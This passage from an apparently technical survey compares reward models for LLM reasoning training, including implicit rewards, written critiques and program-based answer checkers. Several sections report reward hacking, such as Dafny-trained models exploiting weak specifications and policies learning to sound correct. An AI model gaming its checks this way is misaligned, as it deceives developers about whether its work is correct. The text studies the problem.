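| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

On mathematics, the implicit reward models ranked familiar solutions as well as the explicit ones did, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on solutions from another source. After training on chat data, however, they ranked mathematics and code responses ten points better than the explicit models did. Razin, Lin and colleagues do not settle what caused this advantage. Neither kind of model learned much about chat or code from training on mathematics.

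They also tested the idea that implicit rewards are worse because the model has to learn to write correct answers to recognise them. Suppose the reference model gives all the correct solutions to a problem a total probability of one in a trillion. At $\beta=0.1$, an implicit reward can score every correct solution at least 1 higher than every incorrect one while multiplying that probability by at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The model would still almost never produce a correct solution.

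An experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, supported this. The implicit models recognised valid cycles in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but never generated a valid cycle. This weakens Swamy and colleagues' claim that DPO's reward ranks responses poorly because it has to encode what to write. It does not rule out their explanation for why online training produces better policies.

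### Good rankings, unreliable steps

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because they come from different tests. Yuan, Li and colleagues trained on Llama solutions to mathematical problems and ranked model-written solutions to similar problems. Razin, Lin and colleagues also found no disadvantage on familiar mathematical data. PRIME keeps its data familiar by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest solutions. But Razin, Lin and colleagues scored only whole responses, so their experiments don't show whether the scores for individual steps are right.

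*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard implicit reward method with Q-RM, an explicit reward model. With Qwen3-0.6B, the two scored similarly when choosing among solutions, averaging 25.1% and 27.1%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the implicit method's F1 was 25.4%, compared with 38.2% for Q-RM. The ProcessBench gap was smaller with Qwen3-8B, at 42.2% and 45.3%, and absent with Llama-3.2-1B. Part of the gap may come from format, since the training solutions had labelled reasoning stages and the ProcessBench solutions did not. Even a blank line between steps changes an implicit reward, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* leaves out the blank lines when it tests the method.

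To fix this, Gao and colleagues train the score of every partial solution instead of only the total score. If a solution ends in the right answer, their loss pushes up the average log-ratio per token at each point, and if it ends in a wrong one, the loss pushes that average down. A sound opening that leads to a wrong answer gets a low target in that solution, but a high one in others that share the opening and succeed. Over many samples, the score should therefore reflect the chance of success from that point. The method raised the ProcessBench F1 to 39.1% on the smaller Qwen model and 45.6% on the larger one. Both are well below the 73.5% of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which learned from step labels.

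The next table compares average accuracy on five mathematics tests after reinforcement learning.

| Model | GRPO, checked answers only | PRIME | GRPO with the new step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

In tests by Gao and colleagues, PRIME beat GRPO by less than a point on the Qwen models and lost by less than a point on the Llama models. These results support PRIME much less than the four-point gain in the original paper, although Gao and colleagues were testing a rival method. Poor step scores can also lower accuracy, which fell from 14.5% to 13.3% when Gao and colleagues added the standard implicit rewards to GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B.

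### Models that write a critique

A language model can also judge a solution in words. In the simplest version, developers ask it whether the solution is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues compared this version with implicit rewards and a scoring layer, and found that it generalised much like the scoring layer. The weakness of implicit rewards therefore comes from adding up the probabilities of the solution's own tokens, and other scores based on token probabilities do not necessarily have it.

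Other versions write an analysis before giving a verdict. For the pens problem, the critic might recalculate the number of packs, find that the solution uses £3 where it should use £2, and then answer "No". If the problem has a known answer, reinforcement learning can reward the critic for correct verdicts, just as it rewards a solver for correct answers. Models trained this way are often called reasoning reward models.

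*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that generative reward models generalise better to unfamiliar data than models that only output a score. The advantage is less clear on ProcessBench, where o1-mini's written checks beat every trained scorer but GPRM's did worse than the best scorer. These models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from their scores how much the written analysis contributes. A controlled test would train a generative reward model and a scorer from the same model on the same solutions, and give both equal computation at test time.

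A reward model that outputs only a score needs just one forward pass, which Besta and colleagues describe as taking considerably less computation than generating text. If a solution has 300 tokens and its critique has 900, the critic processes four times as many tokens as the scorer and has to generate 900 of them one after another. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer could instead sample more solutions and score them quickly.

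Written critiques are most clearly useful for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between training a proof verifier and a proof generator. The verifier checks proofs for flaws, and its assessment serves as the generator's reward. Training also rewards the generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proof before submitting the final version. As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to judge, so the team applies more computation to verifying them and uses the results as new labels, without human annotators.

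A verifier can give a proof the right mark for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even consists only of two examples, $3+5=8$ and $7+9=16$. It deserves a low mark because examples don't cover every case. A verifier that wrongly classed 8 as odd would also give it a low mark, and a reward based only on the mark would reinforce that error. DeepSeek's team added a second check, called meta-verification, to test whether the reported flaws are real, and says that this greatly reduced the number of invented ones. Both the verifier and the second check may still miss some errors.

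### Programs that check answers

For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek chose rewards computed by programs over learned ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, with two equally weighted rewards. One rewarded accuracy. For mathematics, it required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find the answer and compare it with the correct one. The other rewarded putting the reasoning between designated tags. GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so the format reward no longer affects training once every response has the right tags.

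DeepSeek trained *DeepSeekMath* with a learned reward model a year before R1. For R1's reasoning tasks, the team avoided both outcome and process reward models because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also mentions the extra work of training a reward model.

Cui and colleagues argue that PRIME avoids reward hacking by updating its reward model throughout the run. Their experiment used about 600,000 sampled solutions and a 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't settle whether this would hold at DeepSeek's scale. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), summing the rewards of later steps can make the problem worse because errors in the step scores accumulate and the policy can learn to favour steps that score too highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the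 policy "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

### When the checker is wrong

Answer checkers make mistakes too. A checker extracts the final answer, standardises its formatting and compares it with the stored answer. If it only compares text, it may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2", or "13 pounds" when it is "£13". Mathematical software can recognise many equivalent forms, but not all.

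If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random, the expected GRPO update for each problem keeps its direction but shrinks. With large groups, it shrinks by about 5% if the model solves the problem half the time, and by about 30% if it solves it 95% of the time. In DPO, the mistakes create misleading pairs that teach the model to prefer one correct solution to another. About 5% of the solutions labelled wrong are really correct at a success rate of 50%, and about half are at 95%. In practice, the mistakes are rarely random. A checker that always rejects a certain notation teaches the model to avoid that notation, which does little harm unless some problems require it.

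With code, the more serious danger is accepting wrong programs. If a program is supposed to find the largest number in a list, and the only test is the list 1, 2, 3, a program that returns the last number will pass. More tests reduce the risk but can't cover every input.

Formal verification can prove that code meets a written specification for every input, but the specification may be incomplete. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used GRPO and related methods to train models to write code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. For example, if a specification for sorting only requires the output to be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. After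 Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their code in response to the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two gains come from different tasks and training set-ups, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the first gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

A response can also reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning, as often happened on the hardest problems in ProcessBench. Multiple-choice questions make this more likely. If a model can solve 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets 40% right, and half of its rewarded responses are lucky guesses. Open-ended numerical answers are much harder to guess, so they are better suited to training.

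### When no checker exists

Some proofs can be written in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check them. Tan reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, one of several systems that write such proofs, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems. But someone must first translate each problem into Lean, and the proof checker can't verify that the translation has the same meaning as the original. In one project on advanced mathematics, a team of experts took a month to translate the statement of one key theorem. For proofs in ordinary prose, developers depend on trained verifiers like the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

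Questions about advice, style or policy, such as how to reply politely to a professor, have no formal version or stored answer that a program could check, so developers return to learned preferences. After training R1 on reasoning with rule-based rewards, DeepSeek added a stage of reinforcement learning in which preference reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek had rejected learned rewards for reasoning because a model can exploit them, and the same risk applies here.
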